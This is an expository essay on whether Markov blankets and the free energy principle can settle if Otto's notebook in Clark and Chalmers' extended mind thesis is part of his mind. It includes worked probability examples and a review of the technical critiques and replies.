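# Can an Agent's Boundary Include Its Notebook? Markov Blankets, the Extended Mind and Distributed Cognition

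## Markov blankets and the extended mind thesis

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside a person's body are sometimes literally parts of that person's mind. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued for it with an invented pair of museum-goers. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Most people will grant that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, and they infer that his belief lay partly on the page.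 (They listed themselves as authors in order of their degree of belief in the thesis.)

If the extended mind thesis is right, Otto's boundary includes his notebook as well as his brain. Some philosophers and neuroscientists have hoped to settle whether it does with a concept from statistics, the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the variables inside it from those outside, so that the two groups are independent once the blanket's values are known. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 in work on statistical inference, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later used the concept to mark the boundary between a living system and its surroundings. Whether a Markov blanket can mark Otto's boundary depends on what the definition requires.

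### Conditional independence and Pearl's definition

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one tells an observer nothing about the other. They are conditionally independent, given a third, when this holds for an observer who already knows the third. Among schoolchildren shoe size and vocabulary rise together, but among children of exactly the same age shoe size is no guide to vocabulary. Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, write μ for the variables inside a blanket, η for those outside and *b* for the blanket itself, and define the relation as

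$$\mu \perp \eta \mid b \iff p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b)$$

In words: for someone who knows *b*, the joint probability of inside and outside is just the product of their separate probabilities.

Pearl worked with directed graphs, in which each node is a variable and an arrow runs from one node to another that it directly influences. The node at the tail of the arrow is a parent and the node at its head is a child. The Markov blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. A graph with five nodes is enough to show why all of these have to be there:

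season → pollen → hay fever → sneezing ← pepper

The Markov blanket of hay fever contains pollen (its parent), sneezing (its child) and pepper (the other parent of sneezing). Season is left out because it affects hay fever only through the pollen count, so an observer who knows the count learns nothing more about hay fever from the season. Pepper is included even though it has no influence on hay fever. If the pollen count is high, hay fever and pepper might each have a probability of 1/2, independently of each other, with the person sneezing exactly when at least one is present. A sneeze then raises the probability of hay fever from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning that there is pepper in the air lowers it back to 1/2, and learning that there is none raises it to 1. An observer who knows only about the pollen and the sneeze can therefore still learn something about hay fever from the pepper, so a set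 without pepper would not be a blanket. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, accordingly describes the shielding as statistical rather than causal.

Markov blankets are attractive in practice because they reduce the number of variables one has to consider. In *Extended predictive minds*, Facchin gives the example of a graph of a hundred variables, one of which has a blanket of five members. Anyone estimating that variable can use those five and ignore the rest.

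A Markov blanket may include variables it doesn't need. For example, given pollen, sneezing, pepper and season, hay fever is independent of all other variables, but the first three are enough without season. A Markov boundary is a blanket that would stop being one if any variable were removed. Usage varies, and some works, including *A greedy feature selection algorithm for Big Data of high dimensionality*, use "blanket" only for the minimal set.

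A variable can also have more than one Markov boundary. Suppose the example includes a gauge that always shows the true pollen count. An observer who knows either the gauge reading or the count learns nothing more about hay fever from the other, so hay fever has two Markov boundaries, one containing each. According to *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, a variable's Markov boundary is unique if the intersection property holds. Roughly, this property requires that if each of two variables is irrelevant once the other is known, the pair is irrelevant even when neither is known. The gauge and the pollen count violate it. An exact written record is also a perfect copy, so anyone trying to infer an agent's limits from statistics has to account for such cases.

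### Sensory and active states

Friston puts the blanket around a whole system and divides it in two. Sensory states carry the influence of the outside inward: external states affect them, they affect internal states, and internal states do not directly affect them. Active states carry influence the other way, and external states do not directly affect them. Hipólito and colleagues write the arrangement as four equations for how the average states change over time, with *s* for sensory and *a* for active states:

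$$\dot{\mu} = f_{\mu}(\mu, s, a) \qquad \dot{a} = f_{a}(\mu, s, a)$$

$$\dot{\eta} = f_{\eta}(\eta, s, a) \qquad \dot{s} = f_{s}(\eta, s, a)$$

The external states η do not appear in the upper pair of equations, and the internal states μ do not appear in the lower pair. Internal and external states therefore affect each other only through the blanket. Hipólito and colleagues hold that equations of this form preserve the conditional independence in Pearl's sense. On their account, the structure survives if a dependency is removed, such as that of active states on sensory states, but not if a direct dependency between internal and external states is added.

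The standard example of a system with a Markov blanket is a living cell. Its cytoplasm and organelles are internal, the surrounding fluid is external, and all interaction between them passes through the membrane. Friston's counterexample, which Clark quotes, is a candle flame. The flux of gas destroys any pattern at the flame's surface almost at once, so nothing there is stable enough to serve as a blanket. For an animal, *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* gives the example of the sensory receptors and muscles that bound the nervous system. If that is also Otto's boundary, the page of his notebook is an external state, his eyes supply the sensory states, and his writing hand supplies the active states.

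The definition of a Markov blanket does not mention skin or any other physical covering. When Hipólito and colleagues apply it to neurons, the internal states are the conductances of ion channels and the blanket consists of the voltages before and after the synapse, which do not line up with the edge of the cell. They add that "sensory" and "active" are only names for statistical constructs. By this definition, a blanket could surround a man together with a notebook on the table in front of him. Whether that blanket would be a real boundary in the world or a convenience of the model is a separate question. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) calls the first kind "Friston blankets" and the second "Pearl blankets".

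Friston's reason for expecting real edges is his free energy principle, on which systems that persist can be described as keeping their sensory states unsurprising under a model. Facchin explains the idea with body temperature. Of all the states a human body could be in, only a few are compatible with staying alive, and a living human keeps returning to them, for instance to a temperature near 36.6 °C. The surprisal of a sensory state is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, −ln *p*(*s*), so improbable states have high surprisal. An organism has no direct way to track this quantity. It can track an upper bound on it, the variational free energy:

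$$F = -\ln p(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s)\big]$$

Here *q* is the organism's running estimate of external states, encoded by its internal states. The second term measures how far *q* is from the best estimate available given *s*. This term is never negative, so *F* is never less than the surprisal. Perception lowers *F* by improving the estimate, and action lowers it by changing what the organism senses.

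Low surprisal is high evidence for the model used to calculate it. A system that continues to exist therefore keeps supplying evidence for the model it embodies, which writers on the principle call self-evidencing. The philosopher Carl Hempel had used the term for explanations like that of a galaxy's redshift, where the galaxy's recession explains the redshift and the redshift is a large part of the evidence for the recession. "Model" has a weak sense here. Clark points out that a single-celled organism with a fixed response to chemical gradients may predict nothing, and counts as a model of its surroundings only in the sense that its structure favours the conditions it needs. In these terms, the question about Otto is whether his notebook is part of the model or part of the world being modelled.

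### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers did not use this formalism. They began with Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit into slots below. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to choose the button, while rotating it in imagination takes about 1,000. They also found that players rotated shapes on the screen to find out whether they would fit, not only to place them. Clark and Chalmers added a third, science-fiction option, a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. They asked why, if rotation by implant is cognitive, rotation by button should count as fundamentally different. Answering that the button is outside the head would assume the point at issue.

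The general rule behind this, now known as the parity principle, is that a process outside the head counts as cognitive if we would count it as cognitive were it inside. The rule depends on what the process does, regardless of where it happens. Clark and Chalmers add the idea of a coupled system, in which a person and an external object act on each other and jointly govern behaviour. Removing the object lowers the person's competence, much as removing part of the brain would.

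Clark and Chalmers use Otto to extend their argument from processing to belief. They hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and that Otto's notebook entry plays the same role as Inga's memory. They also describe a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there. Nothing inside the two men's bodies explains why they act differently.

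One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and acquires the belief about the museum when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this account takes "one step too many", because Otto uses the notebook in nearly everything he does, and mentioning it in each explanation would be as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. Another objection is that Otto has to *perceive* the page. Clark and Chalmers answer that if Otto and the notebook form a single cognitive system, information passes between them much as it does within a brain, and not through perception. That seems a fair reply, but it presupposes that the notebook is inside the system, just as the objection presupposes that it is outside. A Markov blanket looks attractive here because it might supply a test that doesn't assume either answer.

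Clark and Chalmers did offer a test of their own. Four features of the case make it plausible that the entry is one of Otto's beliefs:

1. Constant use: where the information would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he finds there as soon as he retrieves it.
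4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the fourth condition, past conscious endorsement, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever endorsing them. They also expected the conditions to be met to varying degrees. A guidebook consulted once does not qualify, but a Filofax might if its owner seldom acts without it. For most people, the internet of 1998 would fail several of the conditions, though certain computer files might meet them. They saw no reason in principle why another person could not play the notebook's role, and gave the example of a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes to eat.

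### Causing cognition and being part of it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that this whole way of arguing confuses causing, supporting or shaping a cognitive process with being part of it. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Adams and Aizawa call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that an object is part of a thinker's cognitive apparatus because it interacts closely with the thinker. As a counterexample, they give the neurons that lead into a muscle. These neurons are tightly coupled to the muscle, and the neurotransmitter released at the junction helps to cause the contraction, yet the neurons are not parts of the muscle and the release is not part of the contraction.

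The example shows that coupling alone is not enough, but it is less clear that Clark and Chalmers ever relied on coupling alone. They required that the coupled parts govern behaviour in the same sort of way that cognition usually does, and nobody thinks that motor neurons do what muscle fibres do. The dispute is then about what "the same sort of way" means. Adams and Aizawa also demand a theory of what makes a process cognitive, which they call a mark of the cognitive. Their own candidate has two parts. The first is that cognitive processes involve non-derived content, that is, states whose meaning does not depend on convention, whereas the words in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on it. The second is that cognitive processes are causal processes of particular kinds, which psychologists find in brains and have not found in brains combined with tools. Adams and Aizawa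 present the second part as an empirical claim that evidence could overturn, and they concede that cognitive psychology has no well-established theory of what the cognitive is.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. In a passage that Adams and Aizawa quote, he suggests that Otto's notebook and Otto's biological memory might fall under one description, as systems that store, transform and retrieve information. Adams and Aizawa answer that DVD players and inkjet printers also process information, by principles very different from the brain's. Their answer has some force against so broad a description, but it leaves open whether a narrower one could include the notebook and exclude the printer. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against both complaints.

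The distinction also matters for Markov blankets. An arrow in a graph represents an influence, which can be between two parts of a single system or between a system and its surroundings.

### The embedded view and cognitive bloat

Critics of the extended mind can accept the embedded view, on which cognition depends heavily on outside things but does not include them. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. He could maintain a detailed inner picture of the room and search it for a match with a stored image of his friend. It takes far less effort to rely on that fact about the room and glance around for signs of life. A psychologist who left out the room would misdescribe what the man's brain has to do, but that does not make the room part of his mind. Rupert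 compares this to economic conditions in 1920s Germany, which are indispensable to understanding the invasion of Poland but are not part of it.

The philosopher Wheeler uses a jigsaw puzzle to show what sets the extended view apart. People who solve a puzzle by picking up pieces and trying them are clearly getting help from the pieces. But only those who hold the extended view count the pieces among the things that realize the thinking, in the same sense as neurons.

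Both views fit the observation that people rely on notebooks, so the choice between them depends on which is the better explanation. Clark and Chalmers argue that theirs is simpler because it gives one explanation for both Otto and Inga. Rupert argues that the embedded view is more conservative because it keeps the ordinary view of where a thinker's boundary lies. He also uses memory research to argue against the philosopher Mark Rowlands, who holds that working memory is largely external. People in conversation keep a fairly detailed running model of what has been said, and someone who tried to keep it on paper, writing and checking notes between remarks, would ruin the conversation. Rupert concludes that internal and external storage are different explanatory kinds. His argument counts against the idea that the two are interchangeable in general, but it is less effective against Otto's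 case, because his notebook holds standing facts, such as an address, that he has time to look up.

Rupert's other objection is to the four conditions. Telephone users always have directory assistance within reach, call it when they need a number, and accept what the operator tells them. The conditions of constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement therefore imply that Otto already has a belief about what every listed subscriber's number is, which is absurd. This is the problem of cognitive bloat, in which a criterion that counts the notebook as part of the mind also counts far too many other things.

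Requiring past endorsement would rule this out, since Otto never consciously accepted all those numbers. Rupert objects that conscious endorsement happens inside the organism, so a theory that requires it gives the organism back the special status that the extended mind thesis was supposed to abolish. He allows that an extended mind theorist can accept this, because her thesis is only that *some* parts of the mind lie outside the organism. But the more authority the inner process has, the more natural it becomes to describe the notebook as something Otto uses. The philosopher William Lycan suggested to Rupert a weaker requirement, that the person merely caused the marks to exist. This doesn't help, because one keystroke can create an enormous database whose contents nobody has read. Rupert also finds the condition of constant use too strict, since people often fail to consult relevant memories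 that are still theirs. If these objections are right, the four conditions fit Otto's case but don't generalise well to others.

Research on distributed cognition starts instead from the whole system that gets a task done, people and instruments together, and follows information as it moves through that system. Edwin Hutchins's central example is a team navigating a large ship. In a remark that Rupert quotes, Hutchins looked for the edge of such a system in what he called steep gradients in the density of interaction among representational media. Such an edge is a matter of degree, whereas a variable either adds to what an observer can learn from the blanket or does not. Rupert leaves groups out of his own assessment. He allows that they may be computational systems of a sort, but doubts that anyone has a clear idea of whether they have mental states. An analyst can be equally cautious about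 the smallest case, treating Otto and his notebook as one memory system and measuring its inputs and outputs while leaving open whether the notebook is part of Otto.

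## What a notebook does to a Markov blanket

When Otto writes an address down and later looks it up, the information goes from his memory to his hand, from his hand to the page, from the page to his eye and from his eye back to his memory. As a graph this is a loop, and Pearl's rule for finding a blanket (take the parents, the children and the children's other parents) works only for graphs without loops. One way round this is to give each variable a new node for each moment, so that every arrow runs forward in time:

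$$m_0 \to a_0 \to n_1 \to s_2 \to m_3$$

Here *m* stands for memory, *a* for the hand, *n* for the page and *s* for the eye, and the subscripts give the time step. The full graph also has arrows from each memory state to the next and from each page state to the next, because memories and ink both last for a while.

### The notebook outside and the notebook inside

There are two natural places to draw the boundary, and they sort the variables differently:

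| | Notebook outside | Notebook inside |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | memory | memory, page, eye |
| Sensory states | eye | light reaching the eye from elsewhere |
| Active states | hand | hand |
| External states | page, street, other people | street, other people |

If the notebook is an internal state, the eye must be one too. Friston's equations do not let internal states affect sensory states directly, and the page affects the eye whenever Otto reads. The light arriving from the street then becomes the sensory state. The hand can remain an active state, because active states may influence both internal and external states.

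The right-hand column assumes that only Otto handles the notebook. Suppose a friend can also write in it. Her pen strokes change the page, which is now an internal state. If the model treats the strokes as external states, it has a direct arrow from outside to inside, which Hipólito and colleagues rule out. Adding the strokes to the blanket as another sensory state fixes this, and each new writer requires a further one. If someone else only reads the notebook, the marks on the page directly influence a person outside, so the marks have to move from the interior into the blanket as an active state.

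If the notebook is outside the boundary, none of this bookkeeping is needed. The friend's writing is an external event, and it reaches Otto through his eyes. A boundary that includes the notebook is therefore simplest when only Otto uses the notebook, and it gets more complicated as more people do.

### Every set of variables has a blanket

A blanket around Otto and his notebook always exists, because any set of variables in a model has one. The blanket can consist of all the other variables, which leaves nothing outside it, so the independence holds trivially. In a graph without loops, applying Pearl's rule to every member of the set and removing the members themselves from the result usually gives a smaller blanket. The same method works for any arbitrary set, such as one made up of Otto's left hand, the second page of his notebook and a lamp post.

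*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which defends the free energy principle, holds that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, given a suitable partition. It also holds that the principle applies to things that it defines by stipulation in terms of their blankets. On this view, finding a blanket around a person and a notebook is no evidence that the two form a unit. It is more informative to ask whether the blanket's members can be divided into sensory and active states, and how much of the past they have to include.

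The graph of Otto's loop shows why the past matters. Applying Pearl's rule to all the memory nodes at once returns every eye and hand node, including the earlier ones. These nodes form a path blanket, which separates the history of the inside from the history of the outside given the whole history of senses and actions. A current-state blanket has to separate inside from outside given only the present state of the eye and the hand.

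### One bit, written down and half forgotten

A small example shows how much these two requirements differ. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is not from any of the works discussed. Otto knows whether the museum opens late on Friday. Let *m*₀ be the answer, which is equally likely to be yes or no. His hand movement encodes the answer exactly, so *a*₀ = *m*₀. The page records the movement as *n*₁, with an error probability of 0.1, perhaps because the pen skips. Meanwhile his memory becomes *m*₁, which has flipped to the wrong answer with probability 0.3. He then leaves the notebook on the table and looks out of the window.

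At this point his eyes show him the street and his hands are still, so his present senses and actions carry no news about the museum. His memory and the page nevertheless agree more often than chance, since they match when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

The information they share is one bit minus the uncertainty that remains about one of them when the other is known:

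$$I(m_1; n_1) = 1 + 0.66\log_2 0.66 + 0.34\log_2 0.34 \approx 0.075 \text{ bits}$$

If the notebook is outside Otto's boundary, his present senses and actions don't form a Markov blanket, because an observer who knew everything about them could still improve a guess about what is written on the page by looking into his memory.

If the observer knows that the hand wrote "yes" earlier, the page reads "yes" with probability 0.9 whatever Otto now remembers, and he remembers "yes" with probability 0.7 whatever the page reads. The four combinations have probabilities 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03, the products of the separate probabilities. Memory and page are therefore independent given what the hand did, so the path blanket holds.

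A better notebook makes the current-state blanket worse at separating Otto's memory from the page. If Otto never forgot, his memory and the page would share about 0.53 bits, and if the pen never skipped either, they would share the whole bit. The leak disappears while he reads the page correctly, because the state of his eye then matches what the page says, but it returns when he looks away and his eye no longer carries that information.

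Biological memory causes the same problem as a notebook. Suppose Inga checks in the morning which exhibition is on. All afternoon her memory will agree with the poster outside the museum more often than chance, even though she is looking at something else. Moving Otto's notebook inside his boundary puts one correlated pair of variables on the same side, but it doesn't remove correlations like the one between Inga's memory and the poster. Any agent that remembers a changeable fact about its surroundings, while its present senses and actions don't reveal that fact, breaks the current-state blanket. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue more generally in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is little reason to assume inside and outside are independent given the present sensorimotor states, and often reason to assume they are not. They find that independence given the sensorimotor history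 follows from mild assumptions.

### When the history is enough

Those assumptions are easiest to see by writing out the probability of a whole history. Outside states must not directly affect internal states or actions, and internal states must not directly affect outside states or senses. If the random disturbances are also independent, the probability is

$$p(\text{history}) = p(\eta_0, s_0, a_0, \mu_0)\prod_t \big[p(\eta_{t+1}\mid \eta_t, s_t, a_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid \eta_t, s_t, a_t)\big]\big[p(a_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t, \mu_t)\,p(\mu_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t, \mu_t)\big]$$

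The expression in the first pair of brackets does not contain the inside μ, and the one in the second does not contain the outside η. Once the history of *s* and *a* is fixed, the product splits into one factor for the outside history and one for the inside history, as conditional independence requires. The starting states must split in the same way, which they do when the page starts blank.

The assumption about disturbances is easy to overlook. A hot afternoon might smudge the ink and also muddle Otto's recall without acting through his senses. Even a complete record of what his eyes and hands did would then not remove the dependency between his memory and the page.

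Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, define sensory and active paths by these same restrictions on influence. They first offer a looser form, in which an undivided blanket may depend on both the inside and the outside, and claim that independent noise then guarantees a path blanket. That claim seems too strong. Suppose Otto's eye registered only whether the page matched his memory, so that memory fed directly into the sensory state. An observer who knew the hand movement and the result of this comparison could work out the page exactly from Otto's memory. With the probabilities above, memory and page would share about 0.43 bits even given the history. As with hay fever, pepper and sneezing, learning about a common effect links its two causes. Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states prevents this, because the inside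 and the outside then never directly influence the same blanket state.

### Sparse coupling at a steady state

The notebook example follows one bit for a few moments, whereas Friston's argument is about systems in a steady state, where the probability distribution over states stays fixed while the states themselves keep changing. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he defined the blanket by which states may influence which. The equations that Hipólito and colleagues use have this pattern of sensory and active states, which writers on the free energy principle call sparse coupling because some of the possible influences are missing. Later works instead define the blanket by the steady-state distribution, requiring internal and external states to be independent given the present blanket states. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai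 proved by counterexample that neither condition implies the other.

Their counterexamples are linear systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, all subject to independent noise. The steady state of such a system is Gaussian, so it has a precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* illustrates a blanket with the precision matrix

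$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

where the rows stand for outside, blanket and inside. Inverting it gives a correlation of 1/3 between outside and inside, but the zeros in the corners show that this correlation disappears once the blanket is known.

In Biehl and colleagues' first system, each variable decays at a rate of 1, every permitted influence has a strength of −2/3, and the forbidden influences are exactly zero. The corner entry of the precision matrix is −12/85. That corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.15, or about 0.017 bits of information shared between inside and outside once the senses and actions are known. This dependence is small, but it isn't specific to the chosen strengths. In the family of systems the example comes from, if one of the two coupling strengths is fixed, the entry is zero at only a few isolated values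 of the other.

In the second system, by contrast, inside and outside influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but the corner entry is zero. So finding a current-state blanket in data doesn't rule out direct influence between inside and outside.

One could try to restore the implication by adding a condition on the dynamics, as some versions of the principle do. Biehl and colleagues show that one such condition, together with sparse coupling, arranges the four kinds of state in a chain: external, sensory, active, internal. Sensory states then have no direct effect on internal states, and active states have none on external states. For Otto, this would mean that what he reads can reach his memory only through his hand. They doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still suitable names in such a system, and that doubt seems justified.

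### Why loops leak

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, trace the problem to the loops. Pearl's rule works in graphs without loops, but when influence runs round a cycle of perception and action, correlations spread over time beyond the variables that touch each other. They calculated the size of the effect for linear systems with weak coupling. Write *H* for the precision matrix, *C* for the strengths of the influences and ς² for the amount of noise. To second order, the entry that ought to be zero is

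$$H_{\eta\mu} \approx -\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\left(C_{\eta s}C_{\mu s}^{\top} + C_{\eta a}C_{\mu a}^{\top}\right)$$

Each term multiplies a blanket state's effect on the outside by its effect on the inside, so inside and outside become dependent when the same sensory or active state affects both. If writing an address down also helps Otto remember it, his hand movement leaves traces on the page and in his memory, and both remain after his hand is back in his pocket. The terms can cancel, but only for particular combinations of effect strengths.

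This second-order effect does not arise in a one-way loop. If memory affects only the hand, the hand only the page, the page only the eye and the eye only memory, both products are zero and the blanket holds approximately when the couplings are weak. Aguilera and colleagues add that it generally fails when they are stronger. Otto's notebook looks like the favourable case, but the worked example leaked because the hand's state decays faster than those of the page and the memory. Their model gives every variable the same basic rate of decay, whereas a page keeps its marks long after the movement that made them.

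Aguilera and colleagues also object to how the principle treats an agent's past. The principle links behaviour to inference through a system's average flow, which is its average rate of change over many trajectories that share the same present blanket state. This average discards the history that led to that state, which for an agent that keeps notes includes everything it has written. In their simulations, with couplings of ±0.1, a variable driven by the average flow drifted away in a random walk, while the true expected state did not.

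Sparse connections do not guarantee a steady-state Markov blanket in nonlinear systems either. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, showed this in two standard models. One was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. The other was an Ising model, a network of units that each take one of two values and influence one another, which they kept out of equilibrium. In the Ising model, systems further from equilibrium also tended to be further from having a blanket. This is awkward for a theory of living things, because organisms stay out of equilibrium as long as they are alive. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, conclude that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks that have no loops and do not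 represent time, and that blankets are highly unusual in living systems.

### What the defenders concede

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept the first result of Biehl and colleagues as "generally true". They reply that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both conditions, and admit that early formulations did not make this explicit. They also agree that one can't identify a steady-state blanket by looking for parents and children in the couplings. They therefore still have to say which sparsely coupled systems have a blanket.

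Their answer starts from a division of the flow, the systematic part of a system's motion, into two components. One is dissipative and carries the system towards more probable states. The other is solenoidal and circulates among states without changing the overall distribution, like water going round in a basin. If *J* is the matrix of direct influences, Γ the strength of the noise and *Q* the solenoidal part, then in a linear system

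$$J = (Q - \Gamma)H$$

Without circulation, *Q* is zero and Γ only rescales each row of *H*, so a missing influence in *J* means a missing dependency in *H*. With circulation, each entry of *J* is a sum of several products, and that sum can be zero when the corresponding entry of *H* is not. Friston and colleagues therefore rule out solenoidal coupling between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. They still allow it within each group, and suggest as examples the vibrations that pass between the air and the eardrum, or the internal rhythms that drive breathing.

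This fairly answers the charge that the principle is inconsistent, but it narrows the principle, and it is doubtful that the narrower version covers agents that write things down. In the weakly coupled systems that Aguilera and colleagues study, the solenoidal coupling between actions and the outside is, to first order, proportional to the effect of actions on the outside. A hand that marks a page therefore has some of the coupling that Friston and colleagues exclude. They do mention the one-way loop, from outside to senses to inside to actions and back, as an interesting exception to their general form.

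Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, reply to Aguilera and Millidge's paper and also begin by agreeing that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket. They then work out exactly when it does. If the solenoidal coupling takes the restricted form and the steady state of the linear system is Gaussian, a blanket exists if and only if

$$Q_{\eta s}H_{s\mu} = 0$$

The first factor is the circulation between outside and senses, and the second is the statistical dependence between senses and inside. In a large system where most things interact only with their neighbours, both factors are vectors of mostly zeros. They rarely have non-zero entries in the same place, so their product is zero with high probability. Nonlinear systems must also satisfy a locality condition, which requires the circulation between two states to depend only on those two states. Heins and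 Da Costa think that cells, neurons and groups of animals may satisfy such conditions because their parts interact over short distances, but they leave checking this to future work.

The sparse coupling conjecture, as stated in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, is that all sufficiently large, sparsely coupled random dynamical systems have a Markov blanket. The paper acknowledges that a blanket is difficult to construct in the critics' examples, which it describes as very low-dimensional and linear. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) reports a result that supports the conjecture: the probability of finding a blanket between two parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. But the result uses "soft blankets", which do not seal the inside off completely. A blanket index measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket, for which the index is zero.

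Making the system larger helps little in the case of a notebook. One could add a million variables to Otto's surroundings, and his memory and the page would still share 0.075 bits, as long as none of the additions to his present senses or actions carried information about the museum. The conjecture is about systems whose connections are typical of some large class, whereas a person maintains a notebook so that one particular part of the world will stay correlated with something they once knew. An index averaged over the whole system might well be close to zero, but the dependency would remain between Otto's memory and the page, where he needs it.

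### From states to paths

The defenders have since moved towards defining blankets over trajectories, or paths. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, writes that this is the proper way to define the boundary of a thing, although *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, which he co-wrote, had used present states. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares the two versions. Given the initial states, the internal paths of a thing are independent of external paths if and only if neither flow depends directly on the other. The version for states requires additional constraints on the solenoidal flow. Most of the counterexamples above therefore do not affect the path version, since their couplings are sparse and their noise is independent. The exception is the second system of Biehl and colleagues, which has a present-state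 blanket but should have no path blanket, because its inside and outside are directly coupled.

Da Costa claims that a system with a path blanket often has a state blanket too, and cites simulations of a primordial soup and of sparsely coupled Lorenz systems. Aguilera and Poc-López also used coupled Lorenz systems and found that sparse coupling does not guarantee a state blanket. These claims are compatible, since Da Costa says only "often". When Otto is at the window, the path blanket holds but the state blanket does not, and it is not rare for an agent to remember something out of sight.

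The principle can also still be described in terms of inference when it is applied to histories. According to *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), each blanket history has a corresponding most likely internal history. If different blanket histories always lead to different internal ones, the internal history can be read as encoding beliefs about what happened outside. In Otto's case, everything he has seen and done would determine a most likely course for his memory, and that course would correspond to a probability for each thing that might be written on the page.

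The path version doesn't determine which side of the boundary the notebook belongs on. Both columns of the table satisfy its conditions, provided that the wider system's blanket includes the strokes of any other writer. The path version is also hard to test, because an analyst who suspects that memory and page are linked only through Otto's own writing needs a record of what he wrote and of anything else he did or saw that might have affected both. If that record is incomplete, the blanket can appear incomplete even when it isn't.

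Most of a long history is irrelevant, so one can try to compress it. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) build blankets from past trajectories using causal states, a tool from the study of complex systems. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for what comes next. Grouping pasts this way gives the coarsest summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does. In the notebook example, the only part of Otto's past seeing and moving that matters for predicting the page is whether his hand wrote "yes" or "no". Rosas and colleagues warn that, despite the word "causal", the summary supports claims about what would have happened under different conditions only if the analyst has observed the whole system. Otherwise it describes prediction alone.

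## The argument that the boundary lies at the nervous system

A path blanket can run around Otto alone or around Otto and his notebook, so anyone who prefers one of these boundaries needs a further reason. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), looks for one in the way brains use evidence. He assumes that everything a brain does serves to minimize prediction error, the mismatch between the sensory input its model of the world predicts and the input it receives. Under some simplifying assumptions, the sum of this error over time is Friston's free energy. Hohwy doesn't defend the assumption but asks what follows from it. His argument has four steps:

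1. A mind finds out about the world by inferring hidden causes from sensory evidence.
2. The evidence arrives at a boundary, and the inferring happens inside it.
3. Things beyond the boundary are causes that the mind has to infer, so they are not parts of what does the inferring.
4. In a human being, the boundary runs through the sensory receptors and the spinal cord.

If all four are true, Otto's notebook is not part of his mind.

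### Evidence and hidden causes

Hohwy calls the line between evidence and its hidden causes the evidentiary boundary, and in a footnote he identifies it with a Markov blanket. He illustrates it with someone who looks out of a window, sees a footprint in the snow and infers that a burglar has been about. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is the evidence for the burglar. If a friend suggests that hoaxers made the print, the person can't answer by citing the burglar, because the belief in the burglar rests on that same print. The person needs independent evidence and can go outside to look for it, but a brain can't, since all its evidence comes through the senses.

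Michael Anderson argues in *Of Bayes and Bullets* (2017) that predictive processing, the general theory that brains work by prediction, implies a mind cut off from the world only if one adds Hohwy's model of perception. Other models of perception don't have this result. The argument for a boundary at the nervous system therefore has force only for people who accept that perceiving is inferring hidden causes.

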